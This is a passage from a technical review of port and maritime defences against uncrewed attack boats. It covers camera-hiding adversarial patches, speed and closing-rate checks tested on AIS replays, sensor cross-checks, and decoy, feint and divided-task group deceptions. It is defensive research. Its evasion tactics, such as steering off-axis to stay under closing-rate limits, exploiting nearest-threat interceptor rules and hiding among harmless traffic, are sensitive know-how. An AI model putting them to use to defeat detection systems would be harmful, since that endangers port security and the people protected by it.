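| What the attacker could use to design the patch | Craft hidden from the detector |
|---|---|
| the exact model | 18–23% |
| another model of the same family | 18–29% |
| only a model of a different kind | 5–8% |

Each percentage comes from only 33 to 37 images, so the gap between 23% and 29% is not meaningful, but the lower figures in the last row suggest that keeping the model secret has some value. Severe glare or spray raised the share of hidden craft by up to 22 percentage points. Bad conditions can hide a boat without any patch, so Reifschneider left out images in which the boat was already hidden, to avoid counting them as successes for the attacker.

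None of the 420 attempts turned a hostile label into a harmless one. The attempts reused the same few dozen images, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent failures, which would make a true success rate above about 0.7% unlikely. Thirty-five independent failures would rule out only rates above about 8%. An earlier team used a similar method on cars and changed the label more than 90% of the time. Reifschneider suggests that the smaller targets, scarcer training images or different detectors may explain the difference, but did not test which. All the patches were digital rather than painted on boats.

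The presence check is the right defence against this design of patch, since a hidden boat leaves an unmatched radar track. That leaves physical disguise, so the rest of the study assumes that a disguise has worked and that the camera reports a harmless class. Reifschneider did not test how often a disguised hull would get that label. Most of the results concern boats labelled recreational, but the shore-camera images contained no speedboats with that label, so how reliably the camera would recognise a real one is also unknown. If the camera reported only "small boat", the check would have to use a broader class with less specific limits.

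### Joining recorded approaches to simulated attacks

No public dataset contains radar tracks of real attacks by uncrewed boats. A simulated attack is easy to produce, but a wholly invented track may differ from real traffic in ways that make it easy to detect. Reifschneider therefore joined the two in what he calls a hybrid replay, which he built as follows:

1. Take the recorded AIS track of a harmless vessel that came near a chosen berth or anchored ship.
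2. Keep the recording unchanged until the vessel first comes within a set distance of that asset.
3. Replace the rest with a simulated run at a steady speed, ending 0.3 nautical miles from the asset (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour).
4. Add random variation in position, speed and course, taken from other recorded tracks, and keep the original gaps between reports.
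5. Give the finished track to the check with the label "fishing", "sailing" or "recreational", as if a camera had assigned it.

Until the simulation starts, the replay is identical to a harmless voyage, so this part serves as a control and any alarm during it is false. The tester can also vary one factor at a time, such as the speed of the attack or the distance at which it starts, while keeping the recorded part the same.

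Reifschneider used AIS data from US coastal waters for 1 to 7 June 2023, and learned normal movement from 95,849 tracks of 13,174 harmless vessels. He chose the asset positions, in five port regions, before fitting anything. He then set the alarm limits on separate harmless encounters, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5% in each class, and never adjusted them to the simulated attacks. Adjusting them could have improved the results on those attacks without showing whether the check would catch others.

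AIS is an imperfect substitute for radar. It leaves out small boats that don't transmit, and an attacker may well resemble one of them. It also lacks radar's errors, such as false echoes, boats lost among waves, and single boats split into two tracks. The attack runs are also artificial. The boat changes speed instantly and never weaves, and Reifschneider paired recorded approaches with attack speeds that some of the vessels could not have reached. He presents the results as a way to compare methods, not as an estimate of how many real attacks a port would detect.

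### Results for direct attacks

Two simple checks did best. One flags a vessel moving too fast for its class, and the other flags one closing on the asset too fast for its class. Both use a value near the top of the range recorded over several minutes, so a single bad measurement doesn't trigger an alarm.

Reifschneider compared them with three fitted models of normal movement. A Gaussian mixture describes normal traffic as a set of overlapping clusters. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a track lies from the class average, allowing for the usual spread of each feature and the correlations between features. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a track as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The table shows the versions that used motion relative to the asset. The attacks are direct runs by boats labelled recreational, starting within 4 nautical miles.

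| Method | False alarms, all traffic | Detected at 15 knots | Detected at 20 knots | Detected at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.8% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 96.2% |
| Closing rate | 4.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Either of the two | 4.9% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Isolation forest | 5.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.3% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 80.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 61.8% |

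(The combined check appears slightly worse than closing rate alone because the closing-rate check could not score one of the replays, and the combined figure counts that replay as a miss.)

At 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check detected about eight times as many attacks as the speed check. The speed check raised an alarm in 12% of these attacks, but most of those alarms also occurred on the original harmless voyage, so it detected almost none of the attacks because of the attack itself.

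The fitted models probably did worse because they combine all the features. A boat on a steady, straight course at moderate speed is normal in most respects, so its one abnormal feature, a rapid approach to the asset, counts for less. The comparison also somewhat favours the simple check, which measures exactly the feature that distinguishes a direct run from ordinary traffic. A model with more features might narrow the gap against a more varied attacker.

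The sample is small. At the highest speed that Reifschneider took from normal traffic in each class (about 30 knots for recreational boats), 121 replays started within 4 nautical miles. They came from 56 recorded trips, because one trip could supply several replays with different starting distances, so he calculated the margins of error from the number of trips. For recreational boats at about 30 knots, the 95% interval is 86% to 99% for the speed check and 91% to 100% for closing rate. Only 17 of the 121 replays were labelled as fishing or sailing, too few to say how well the check works for either class.

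### False alarms on recreational craft

The combined check falsely flagged 37 of 757 harmless encounters (4.9%). Adding the speed check to the closing-rate check produced only five more false alarms, because the closing-rate check had also flagged 16 of the 21 harmless encounters that the speed check flagged.

Recreational craft made up a third of the encounters but triggered 31 of the 37 alarms, with an alarm in 12.3% of their encounters. A fast attack boat is likely to imitate a pleasure boat, so the check gives the most false alarms in the traffic where a defender most needs it.

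Vessels that came close to the asset also set off alarms more often than average. The speed check flagged 16% of the harmless encounters that Reifschneider used to build the main set of replays, and the closing-rate check flagged 31%. Those vessels had to approach closely enough and report often enough to supply a replay, so they were harder to tell from attackers than ordinary traffic was. A marina beside a naval berth would produce many such encounters, and the false-alarm rate there should be well above 4.9%.

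Detection also depends on how often reports arrive. When Reifschneider spaced reports using gaps sampled from the training tracks, with a median of about three minutes, detection fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for attacks that started within 4 nautical miles and by 10 to 14 points for those that started at 12. A check can respond only when a new report arrives. Radar updates far more often and might shorten the delay, but it would add noise. The study tested neither effect.

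### Why speed and closing rate work better together

For a stationary asset, the closing rate depends on the boat's speed and on the angle between its course and the direction of the asset:

closing rate = speed × cos(angle)

A boat that steers 45 degrees off the direct line to its target closes at 71% of its speed, and one that steers at right angles to that line doesn't close at all.

Pleasure boats often pass an anchored ship at speed, but they seldom head straight for it at speed. A speed limit strict enough to catch a 15-knot attacker would flag far too many of the boats passing by. A closing-rate limit can be much stricter without flagging those boats.

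An attacker who knows about the closing-rate check can keep the closing rate low by steering to one side. A faster boat must steer further to the side, and steering doesn't reduce its speed. When Reifschneider tried this type of approach at high speed, the closing-rate check flagged only 27% of the runs, but the speed check flagged 104 of 105. Aiming at a point one or two nautical miles to the side of the asset and then turning in didn't help either, because the boat still closed quickly on the first leg. The combined check flagged at least 97% of these runs.

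To stay under both limits, a boat has to give up speed as well as a direct course, and that takes time. The distance to the asset shrinks at the closing rate, so if the closing rate never exceeds a limit c, then

time to arrive ≥ (starting distance − final distance) / c

This holds for every route. Suppose the limit is 8 knots and a boat starting 6 nautical miles out has to reach the asset itself. It needs at least 45 minutes, whereas a boat heading straight in at 40 knots needs 9. Unlike the earlier bound based on top speed, this one does not require the defender to know what engines the boat has.

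But the delay protects the asset only if somebody uses the extra time. When the simulated boat stayed under both limits, the combined check flagged little beyond the false alarms already present in the recorded voyages. Reifschneider argues plausibly that a longer approach gives other defences more opportunity to detect the boat, but the study includes no patrol, lookout or second camera that could do so. A port that relies on the delay should plan how to use it, for example by issuing a radio challenge to any boat that has been approaching for a long time.

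### When detection comes too late

An attacker can also approach slowly at an angle and turn towards the asset near the end. The turn raises the closing rate, and in one set of such runs the check flagged 96 of 103, but the median warning was only half a minute.

Direct attacks that start close to the asset have the same problem. The next table gives the median warning for recreational boats at about 30 knots, counting attacks the check missed as zero.

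| Distance at which the attack starts | Duration of the attack | Warning from speed | Warning from closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nautical miles | 7.2 min | 5.1 min | 5.3 min |
| 6 nautical miles | 11 min | 9.1 min | 9.3 min |
| 12 nautical miles | 23 min | 19.4 min | 9.6 min |

The closing-rate check operates only within 6 nautical miles of the asset, so it gives almost no extra warning when an attack starts further out. The speed check has no such limit, which is another reason to run both. Slower attacks, at 15 to 20 knots from 6 or 12 nautical miles, left 15 to 21 minutes of warning. But of the 104 recreational replays used to test attacks within 4 nautical miles, 24 started so close that their median warning was zero, although the checks flagged all 24.

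A slow, innocent-looking approach thus helps an attacker by bringing the boat close before the attack begins. The study assumes, without testing, that an attacker could imitate the recorded approach perfectly. It also used a fixed set of attack paths, without a search program to find better ones, so an adapting opponent of the kind described in the test procedure might do better than any path in the study.

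### How much the camera's label adds

To test whether limits set for each class work better than shared ones, Reifschneider gave every class the same limits. Detection of recreational boats by closing rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points at 15 knots and 4.9 points at 20 knots, and the margin of error for the first figure extends to zero. Most of the benefit on these runs therefore comes from measuring movement relative to the asset, and would largely remain if the camera failed or misread the class.

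The label matters more at the slow and fast extremes of normal traffic. Sailing boats are slow, so a strict limit for them exposes a disguised boat that would pass as an ordinary motorboat. With the shared limit, the closing-rate check caught none of the nine sailing replays instead of all nine, though these came from only five trips. Ferries approach their berths quickly, and the shared limit flagged 12 of 151 ferry encounters, raising the check's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 5.1%.

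Separate limits also give an attacker a reason to imitate a class with a loose limit. A designer can reduce that advantage by checking each boat against the strictest limit among the classes that a hull of its size could imitate. This would raise more false alarms, and the study doesn't measure how many. The check also can't assess vessels whose class has no model, such as military or unidentified vessels. An operator's display should mark these as "not checked", since a blank would look the same as a pass.

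### Cross-checks on an uncrewed research vessel

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) covers a related problem, in which a remotely operated vessel builds a picture of its surroundings from AIS, radar and a camera, and an attacker tries to insert objects that aren't there. The researchers collected data with the University of Plymouth's uncrewed vessel Bauza between 2022 and 2024 and trained a separate detector for each input.

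Their system then applies three checks to each contact. It looks for a matching contact from another sensor, compares the two positions, and compares the vessel's size as declared by AIS with the size of its radar echo. The third check is for an attacker who broadcasts the AIS identity of a tanker and places a buoy at the reported position to supply the echo. Each check raises or lowers the detector's confidence by a fixed amount:

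final confidence = initial confidence ± d₁ ± d₂ ± d₃, limited to between 0 and 1

If each check adds or subtracts 0.3, a false AIS ship that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks drops to 0, and a real boat that starts at 0.5 and passes all three rises to 1.

Walter and colleagues measured the average squared error of scores that should be 1 for a real object and 0 for a false one. They used 300 scenes without an attack, 100 for the pixel test, and 100 for each number of false contacts.

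| Test | Detectors alone | With cross-checks | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Altered pixels that create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch aimed at the camera only | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

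The cross-checks eliminated the error when the attacker created a single false contact or attacked only the camera. Retraining the camera's detector on examples of patches reduced its error only to 0.199. Against altered pixels, JPEG compression did better than the cross-checks, with an error of 0.195. The researchers warn that compression can also erase small, distant vessels and does nothing against false AIS messages.

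They suggest that more false contacts help the system by giving it more information. That fits the change from three contacts to five, but not the much larger change from one to three, where the error rose from zero to 0.514. One possible reason for that rise is that several false AIS and radar contacts can match each other. A presence check treats agreement between sensors as evidence that an object is real, so an attacker who can write to two sensors can fake that agreement.

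The system also treats a mismatch differently from a port's presence check. On the research vessel, a contact that only one sensor reports gets a lower confidence score, because the vessel might change course to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. In a port, a radar track that no camera confirms may be a hidden attacker, so it should receive more attention. Walter and colleagues show the lower score to a human operator instead of deleting the contact, so someone can still investigate. A designer who used the same scoring in a port and filtered out low-scoring contacts would remove the boats that the presence check is meant to find. Many of them would be small boats without AIS, which have one fewer sensor to confirm them.

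None of the three checks uses a contact's movement over time. They can expose a buoy that poses as a tanker, but a real skiff that broadcasts a skiff's identity passes all of them. The two approaches therefore cover different deceptions, and a port could run both.

### When the radar is wrong

Both maritime studies depend on radar being hard to deceive. Reifschneider assumes that the attacker can't falsify radar measurements at all, and Walter and colleagues assume that matching a large ship's echo would take an object of similar size. But a radar is also a computer on a network, and *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) lists false echoes on a radar screen among the known ways to deceive a ship's sensors. In one of Wright's experiments, electromagnetic interference with the heading sensor that orients the radar picture made the display jump and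 distort. A fixed radar on shore doesn't need that sensor, but false echoes could affect it too.

Wright recommends combining sensors that work on different principles and training software to recognise the signs of interference in each. This helps to identify a radar that has started to behave oddly. It helps less with a single clean false echo, because a presence check cannot distinguish it from a boat that has hidden itself from the camera. The guards would have to send someone to look, which would leave fewer people to watch the other boats.

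## How several vessels or aircraft can deceive together

If a port sends its only guard boat to investigate a strange radar echo, it has no guard boat left to respond to a second vessel. An adversary with several craft can create this situation on purpose, and software that scores each object separately, as Çöçelli and Arkın's threat function does, is poorly suited to detecting it.

Group deceptions fall into four families, according to what they do to the assessment.

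| Deception | Assumption it exploits | Trace in the relations between tracks |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy draws attention from another object | guards can respond to every high score, as if their attention had no limit | a different craft gets closer while the guards follow the decoy |
| A feint suggests the wrong target | a track that points at an asset reveals what the adversary wants | the threat to one asset fades while the threat to another grows |
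| An attacker hides among harmless traffic | an object's neighbours don't matter, or make it look more ordinary | the attacker adjusts to its neighbours, but they don't adjust to it |
| Several craft divide a task | a hostile act is visible in a single track | behaviours that are harmless alone fit together in time and place |

The families can overlap, since a boat that feints towards one berth also acts as a decoy for a boat heading to another.

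Much of the evidence can be in how several tracks combine, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plan needs three boats, each behaving in a different innocent-looking way. A harmless boat shows any one of these behaviours 10% of the time, and a hostile boat 20%. Each boat then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which hardly changes its score, and multiplying the three ratios gives only 8. But the members of a team act together, so all three behaviours appear together 20% of the time. Three unconnected harmless boats would produce the same combination with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the true ratio is 200.

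But harmless boats are often connected too. Fishing crews leave on the same tide, tugs work in pairs, and pilot boats go out to meet ships. If three harmless boats show the combination 5% of the time, the ratio drops to 4. A designer therefore has to learn how ordinary vessels move relative to each other before treating any of these traces as suspicious.

Real incidents seldom show whether a group meant to deceive. The six boats that approached a tanker south of Aden in July 2026 turned away after warning shots, and it's unclear whether some were there to distract the guards. The earlier Houthi attempts that Ambrey described are a clearer case of a divided task, because operators steered the explosive boat from a second skiff, but that skiff may have served only to control the boat. The false AIS tracks of nine Swedish warships in 2021 show that a group of decoys need not physically exist,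 at least when the defender relies on AIS. The measured results below come from simulations, a wargame and an online experiment, so they can't show how often adversaries use such methods.

### Losing the main threat by chasing the nearest one

A defender who always goes after the nearest object can miss the most dangerous one even if nobody sends a misleading signal. In *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)*, Sharma, Sinha and Weintraub (2026) simulated three uncrewed vehicles crossing a corridor guarded by two interceptors. They took the perspective of the team trying to get through. One vehicle mattered most, and the other two were an escort and a decoy. Each vehicle steered independently, using the same rule to head for its own goal and avoid places where an interceptor could catch it. The three exchanged no messages.

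In one experiment, each interceptor always headed for whichever vehicle was closest. The interceptors caught the escort and the decoy but never turned towards the main vehicle, which reached its goal. The separation between the routes was enough to produce this result, which the researchers call a form of "passive geometric deception".

The set-up guaranteed that at least one of the three vehicles would get through, because there were only two interceptors and each stayed where it was after making a capture. The nearest-object rule determined only which vehicle that was. Interceptors that resumed the chase might have caught the main vehicle too. The experiment was also a single run from one set of starting positions.

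Sharma and colleagues ran 100 further trials with interceptors that patrolled instead of chasing, and varied the interceptors' positions, speed and range. At least one member of the team got through every time. A lone vehicle using the same steering rule succeeded in 66% of trials, and a lone vehicle that ignored the interceptors succeeded in 26%. Most of the team's advantage comes from having three attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently 66% of the time, at least one of three succeeds with probability

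1 − 0.34³ ≈ 96%

The trials counted the arrival of any vehicle, including the decoy, as a success, so the perfect score overstates the danger if only the main vehicle is armed. A true success rate of 97% would also produce 100 successes in a row about one time in twenty. The paper mistakenly gives its headline improvement as 35.8 percentage points, but the rise from 72% to 97.8% is 25.8 points, or 35.8% in relative terms.

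A fishing boat that happens to be closer than the attacker would draw such a defender away just as well. An evaluator can therefore test for this weakness without inventing a deceptive plan, by placing a harmless vessel closer to the guards than the attacker is and checking where the system sends them.

### Feints in a wargame

Feints can be hard to recognise even for a defender who sees every movement. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the results of two experiments that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in 2005 in its RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) programme. Live players controlled both sides in simulated ground combat in a city, where 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles faced 20 small teams of insurgents.

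The friendly commander received predictions either from the RAID software or from a staff of four experienced people. The same commander played each mission both ways, several days apart. The five wargamers on the opposing side didn't know whether they faced the software or the staff, and said afterwards that they couldn't tell.

One part of the software looked for deception by combining its observations with estimates of what the enemy would give up to attempt a deception and what it would gain if the deception worked. The opposing players attempted nine feints, of which the software identified four and the human staff three. Ownby and Kott state that the difference is not statistically significant. If both had nine feints to find, the 95% intervals are roughly 14% to 79% for the software and 7% to 70% for the staff, so the data can't show which was better. Ownby and Kott don't report the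 number of false feint alerts, so it is hard to judge how useful the four correct ones were.

Missing sensor data can't explain the failures, because both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit. The software also predicted where enemy units would go with about half the staff's average error, yet it missed more than half of the feints. The experiment is two decades old and took place in simulated streets, so its detection rates are weak evidence about boats or aircraft. But it does suggest that better tracking alone would not solve the problem at sea, where defenders know much less.

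### Hiding how a team will divide

An adversary with many craft can also conceal how many it will send to each target. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that has to send set shares of its members to several places. An observer knows the possible ways of dividing the team, called allocations, but not which one the team has chosen. In the simulated example, the team moves across a grid of 100 cells with three goals. One goal receives half the team under both possible allocations, and the allocations differ in which of the remaining two goals receives the rest.

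The observer expects members to take short routes with some inefficiency, much like the observer in the single-mover formula. For each allocation, it calculates the probability of each member's path, then multiplies those probabilities to compare the allocations. It therefore assesses the whole team's plan, but it treats each path as an independent draw from the same random pattern and ignores whether members travel together or react to each other.

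Multiplying the members' probabilities makes team size matter a great deal. If each member's path is only 1.2 times more probable under the decoy allocation than under the true one, 20 members give a ratio of 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 in favour of the decoy. Adding members therefore makes an honest team easier to read and a deceptive team more misleading. But if the members are following a common plan, their paths are not independent evidence, and multiplying makes the observer much too confident. Bhutia and colleagues met the same problem when their software treated successive seconds of one flight as independent.

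To measure deception, Chen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all paths of P(path) × log[P(path) / Q(path)]

Let P be the team's actual pattern of movement, Q₁ the pattern that the observer expects for the true allocation, and Q₂ the pattern it expects for a decoy allocation. Then

exaggeration = KL(P, Q₁) − KL(P, Q₂)

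This is the average evidence that each member's path gives for the decoy allocation, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. To be ambiguous instead, a team minimizes the largest divergence between its pattern and any of the expected patterns, which keeps it as close as possible to all of them at once.

The researchers then tested the strategies on 320 people recruited online, three of whom later withdrew. Each participant saw five sampled paths at five stages of the journey and guessed the team's two goals. Some saw honest paths and others saw paths from one of the deceptive strategies. The researchers told one group about the deception in advance and the other only afterwards. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They scored that number if both guesses were right, half of it if one was right, and its negative if both were wrong.

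Both strategies lowered the scores, mostly before the later stages, and exaggeration lowered them more than ambiguity did. Scores were high for every strategy by the end, when the paths had reached or nearly reached the goals. The warning made no consistent difference, so telling operators that deception is possible may not help them much unless they also learn what to look for.

The score falls when people guess wrongly and also when they guess correctly but are unsure. The difference matters to a defender, because an unsure commander might at least keep some guards in reserve.

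Participants also tended to choose goals close to the starting point. They scored better on honest paths to the nearer pair of goals than on those to the more distant pair, and the difference remained when the researchers mirrored the pictures and repeated the test with another 315 people. The true goals in the main comparison were nearer, so this bias probably helped people guess correctly. A team whose true target is further away might deceive them more easily.

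### Spreading a task across many members

Suppose an intruder takes control of a company's delivery drones and needs just one to land at the intruder's location. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception*, use this example to study a task divided among many craft. A supervisor has given each drone a route to a customer. Wind can push a drone off course or force it to land, so a drone in the wrong place may have ended up there by accident.

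The supervisor assesses each drone separately, comparing how probable its path is under the assigned route and under the intruder's plan. The researchers measure deception by the KL divergence of the drone that deviates most from its assigned behaviour. Their program makes that divergence as small as possible while giving the team a required chance of success. If p₁ to pₙ are the drones' individual chances of reaching the intruder's location, then

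team's chance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In an example with two drones, the assigned routes gave the first a 0.9% chance of such a landing and the second a 9% chance, or about a 10% chance that at least one would land this way. The intruder's plan raised the individual chances to 23% and 48%, which gives the pair the required 60%. The second drone took the larger share because its assigned route already made such a landing more likely, so it could raise its chance with less deviation.

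In a larger team, each member can take on a smaller share of the task. The next table applies the formula to drones with equal chances, again for a team that needs 60%.

| Number of drones | Chance each drone needs | Team's chance after losing one drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 37% | 37% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 11% | 55% |

Each vessel or aircraft added to the group lets the others behave more normally and makes the loss of any one less important. But the attacker must use many drones, most of which never reach the target.

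Probine and colleagues also studied a supervisor who removes the most suspicious drones, but only up to a limit, because removing an honest drone does harm. The intruder can respond by making some drones deviate openly so that the supervisor removes them first. The remaining drones must then do more of the task and become easier to detect.

In a simulation with eight drones, the supervisor had to give up the most when the team mixed decoys with other drones. With no decoys, the supervisor had to remove only one drone to push the team's chance of success below 60%. With seven decoys, every drone deviated so much that the supervisor lost little by removing them all. But the 60% threshold makes it easy to count the team as defeated. By the table's figures, a team of eight equal drones would still have a 55% chance after losing one, and few port operators would consider that safe.

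The supervisor in this model knows the intruder's plan exactly and can compare each path with it, which a port could not do. However, it never combines the evidence from different paths. Suppose each of eight drones produces an average log likelihood ratio of 0.5, a factor of only 1.6. If the supervisor knew that all eight followed one plan, it could add the logarithms and get 4, a factor of about 55. Minimising the worst individual deviation therefore hides each member but not necessarily the team. The researchers leave other measures of the team's detectability to future work.

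The drones don't communicate during the flight. One planner calculates all the behaviours beforehand, and each drone follows its own instructions regardless of what happens to the rest. A defender therefore can't assume that cooperating craft will exchange radio messages or react to each other's movements. The only trace may be that several craft deviate slightly in ways that serve the same purpose.

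The supervisor can also make deception harder in advance by assigning routes that keep away from the places the intruder wants to reach, so that a drone has to deviate more to get there. Probine and colleagues found such routes using the same method.

### Coordinated paths without an observer

Teams whose members adjust to each other require more computation. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* describes a method that plans a few steps ahead, moves the team, and then plans again. The method scores every possible joint move using each member's progress towards its true and false goals, and terms that link the members, such as a shared energy budget. It then chooses a move at random, with lower-scoring moves more likely. Because it replans often, it can respond to an obstacle or a moving goal.

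The computation needed for full coordination grows quickly as craft are added. If each craft has four possible moves and the program plans three steps ahead, one craft has 4³ = 64 options. Planning four craft separately means checking 4 × 64 = 256 options, but planning them jointly means checking 64⁴, or nearly 17 million. The planner's developers suggest searching only the promising options and linking only some of the craft. The craft must also share their goals and settings, but arranging changes in advance reduces the need for messages.

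The assumed observer watches passively, expects craft to take the best path to their goals, and does not reason about the group. The simulations don't include an observer who guesses the goals. For a single mover, the developers calculate an alignment score, which compares the angle between its course and the direction of the true goal with the corresponding angle for the false goal. In one test, all 500 simulated paths pointed more towards the false goal on average. (The paper describes such scores as negative, but its formula gives a positive value if the angles are unsigned.) The score measures only the path's direction, so a path that points at a false goal might still fail to convince an observer.

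For groups, the paper gives only example paths, with no estimate of how often the deception would succeed. In one example, two craft share a limited number of steps, and the one that uses less energy per step takes the longer deceptive detour. In another, two pairs of robots each carry a bar through a doorway, and one pair first heads for the other pair's door. In a third, volleyball players threaten one side of the net while keeping an attack open on the other. These examples show that a program can generate coordinated misleading movement within a shared limit. The first example may also help a defender, because it suggests that an adversary will tend to give the longest detours to the craft with the most energy to spare, such as uncrewed boats with plenty of fuel.

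Some earlier work did include an active opponent. *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary* (2020) simulates a team that knows which of several landmarks is valuable and an adversary that tries to identify it by watching all the members move. One version of the adversary followed fixed rules and another learned. Both knew whom to watch, just as the observer in the allocation study knew who belonged to the team.

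*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) notes that most goal recognition still deals with a single actor, whereas an observer of several must infer both who is cooperating and what each team wants. Six tracks can be grouped in 203 ways, and ten tracks in 115,975, before the software considers a single goal. Researchers proved in 2010 that recognising the plans of several actors is NP-complete when their number can vary, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical software therefore has to discard most groupings without examining them. If it links only craft that are close together, for example, it will overlook accomplices who stay apart.

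## Assessing a group together

Joint assessment judges several objects under one hypothesis about the group, instead of scoring each alone. It can use evidence from how the tracks relate to each other, such as one boat holding the guards' attention while another closes in. It also requires deciding which objects to group and what to assume they are doing, and either decision can be wrong.

### From tracks to roles

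A joint assessment has four steps.

1. **Choose candidate groups.** The software links tracks that have something in common, such as staying close together, turning at about the same time, leaving from the same place or converging on the same asset. It should let a track belong to several candidate groups for as long as possible, because a mistake here carries over to every later step.

2. **State hypotheses about each group.** "Hostile" is too vague. Five boats may be unrelated and harmless, harmless and travelling together, all attacking, one attacker among bystanders, or one attacker with four decoys. Each of these predicts different movements.

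3. **Score the tracks under each hypothesis.** The software calculates one likelihood ratio for the whole set of tracks, comparing the hypothesis with harmless traffic, and multiplies it by the hypothesis's prior odds.

4. **Assign roles.** Guards stop particular boats, so they need to know which one is probably the attacker. If each of five boats can be an attacker, a decoy or a bystander, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible assignments.

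After the last step, the software may have to return to the beginning. For example, if the best assignment contains three decoys but no attacking boat, the attacker is probably missing from the group.

### How much five similar boats add

Suppose five boats approach a berth, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the prior odds of a joint attack are 1 in 1,000. One boat's track raises the odds to 0.003, too low to raise an alarm. If the five tracks are independent evidence, their ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, which raises the odds to 0.243 and the probability of an attack to about 20%.

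The tracks are seldom independent. The boats share the same wind, tide and channel, so a single cause may turn all five towards the berth. If the five tracks provide only as much evidence as two independent tracks, the ratio is 3² = 9 and the probability is about 0.9%.

| Boats' worth of independent evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9% |
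| 3 | 27 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243 | 20% |

A designer can estimate the right row from recorded traffic. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and every pair of boats has the same correlation ρ, whether the boats are hostile or harmless, then n boats are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. Five boats are worth two when ρ is 0.375. At that correlation even a hundred boats would be worth fewer than 1/0.375 ≈ 2.7, so a large group can look far more alarming than it should to software that simply multiplies.

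Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. In the earlier example of three boats, the true joint ratio was 200, not 8, so a designer can't just apply a standard discount.

### One attacker among four ordinary boats

Suppose one boat has a ratio of 20 and the other four have 0.5 each. Multiplying all five gives 20 × 0.5⁴ = 1.25, so the group looks almost neutral. But multiplying is correct only if all five boats are hostile, and four of them don't behave like hostile boats.

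If exactly one boat is hostile and it could equally well be any of them, the correct combined ratio is the average:

(20 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 4.4

The wrong group hypothesis thus hides the attacker. The same calculation works for any number of hostile boats. It multiplies the ratios within each possible set of that size, then averages the products.

| Hostile boats assumed | Five boats at 3 | One boat at 20, four at 0.5 |
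|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 81 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 243 | 1.25 |
| any of these, equally likely | 73 | 3.0 |

Averaging suits the second group but would discard most of the evidence in the first, where it gives 3 instead of 243. The last row is a compromise that doesn't require choosing whether to average. With five equally weighted hypotheses, the combined ratio is always at least a fifth of the ratio for the best hypothesis.

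The prior odds also have to match the hypothesis. If the odds that any given boat is a lone attacker are 1 in 1,000, the boat with a ratio of 20 has odds of 0.02 when scored alone. The hypothesis that exactly one of the five boats is an attacker has prior odds of about 5 in 1,000. Multiplying these by the group's ratio of 4.4 gives 0.022, so grouping does not lower the odds. If the designer keeps 1 in 1,000 for the group, the result is 0.0044, and an attacker would gain by sailing near harmless boats. One safeguard is to keep each boat's own score and let the group score raise an alert but never cancel one, though this adds false alarms.

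Assigning roles is easy in this example. If exactly one boat is hostile, the probability that it is the boat with the ratio of 20 is 20/22, or 91%.

Decoys need a separate model because the ratio of 0.5 only measures how well a boat's behaviour fits an attacker. Suppose decoys behave like these four boats 1.5 times as often as harmless boats do. If the boat with the highest ratio is the attacker and the other four are its decoys, the ratio for the group is 20 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 101. Averaged over which of the five boats might be the attacker, it is still at least 20. The software can calculate this only if somebody has described how decoys behave, and recorded examples of decoys are even rarer than those of attacks.

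### Weighted rules on exercise data

*Maritime Threat Detection Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Auslander, Gupta and Aha, 2012), a study for the US Naval Research Laboratory, compared several ways of recognising small-boat attacks. The data came from a 2010 exercise in San Diego Bay, in which two uncrewed vessels escorted a valuable ship through a channel to open water and two boats with human operators occasionally "attacked" it. The recordings also contained ordinary civilian traffic.

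The most expressive method was a Markov logic network, which is a list of if–then rules with a weight for each. A situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible:

P(situation) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

Here nᵢ is the number of times rule i holds, wᵢ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A situation becomes about three times as probable each additional time a rule with a weight of 1.1 holds.

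The researchers compared this network with two models that represent fewer relations (a hidden Markov model and a conditional random field) and with a perimeter rule. They trained each method on one 53-minute recording and tested it on another, then swapped the recordings. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that were attacks, and recall is the share of attack records that the method flagged.

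| Method | F1, set 1 | F1, set 2 | Precision, set 1 | Precision, set 2 | Recall, set 1 | Recall, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
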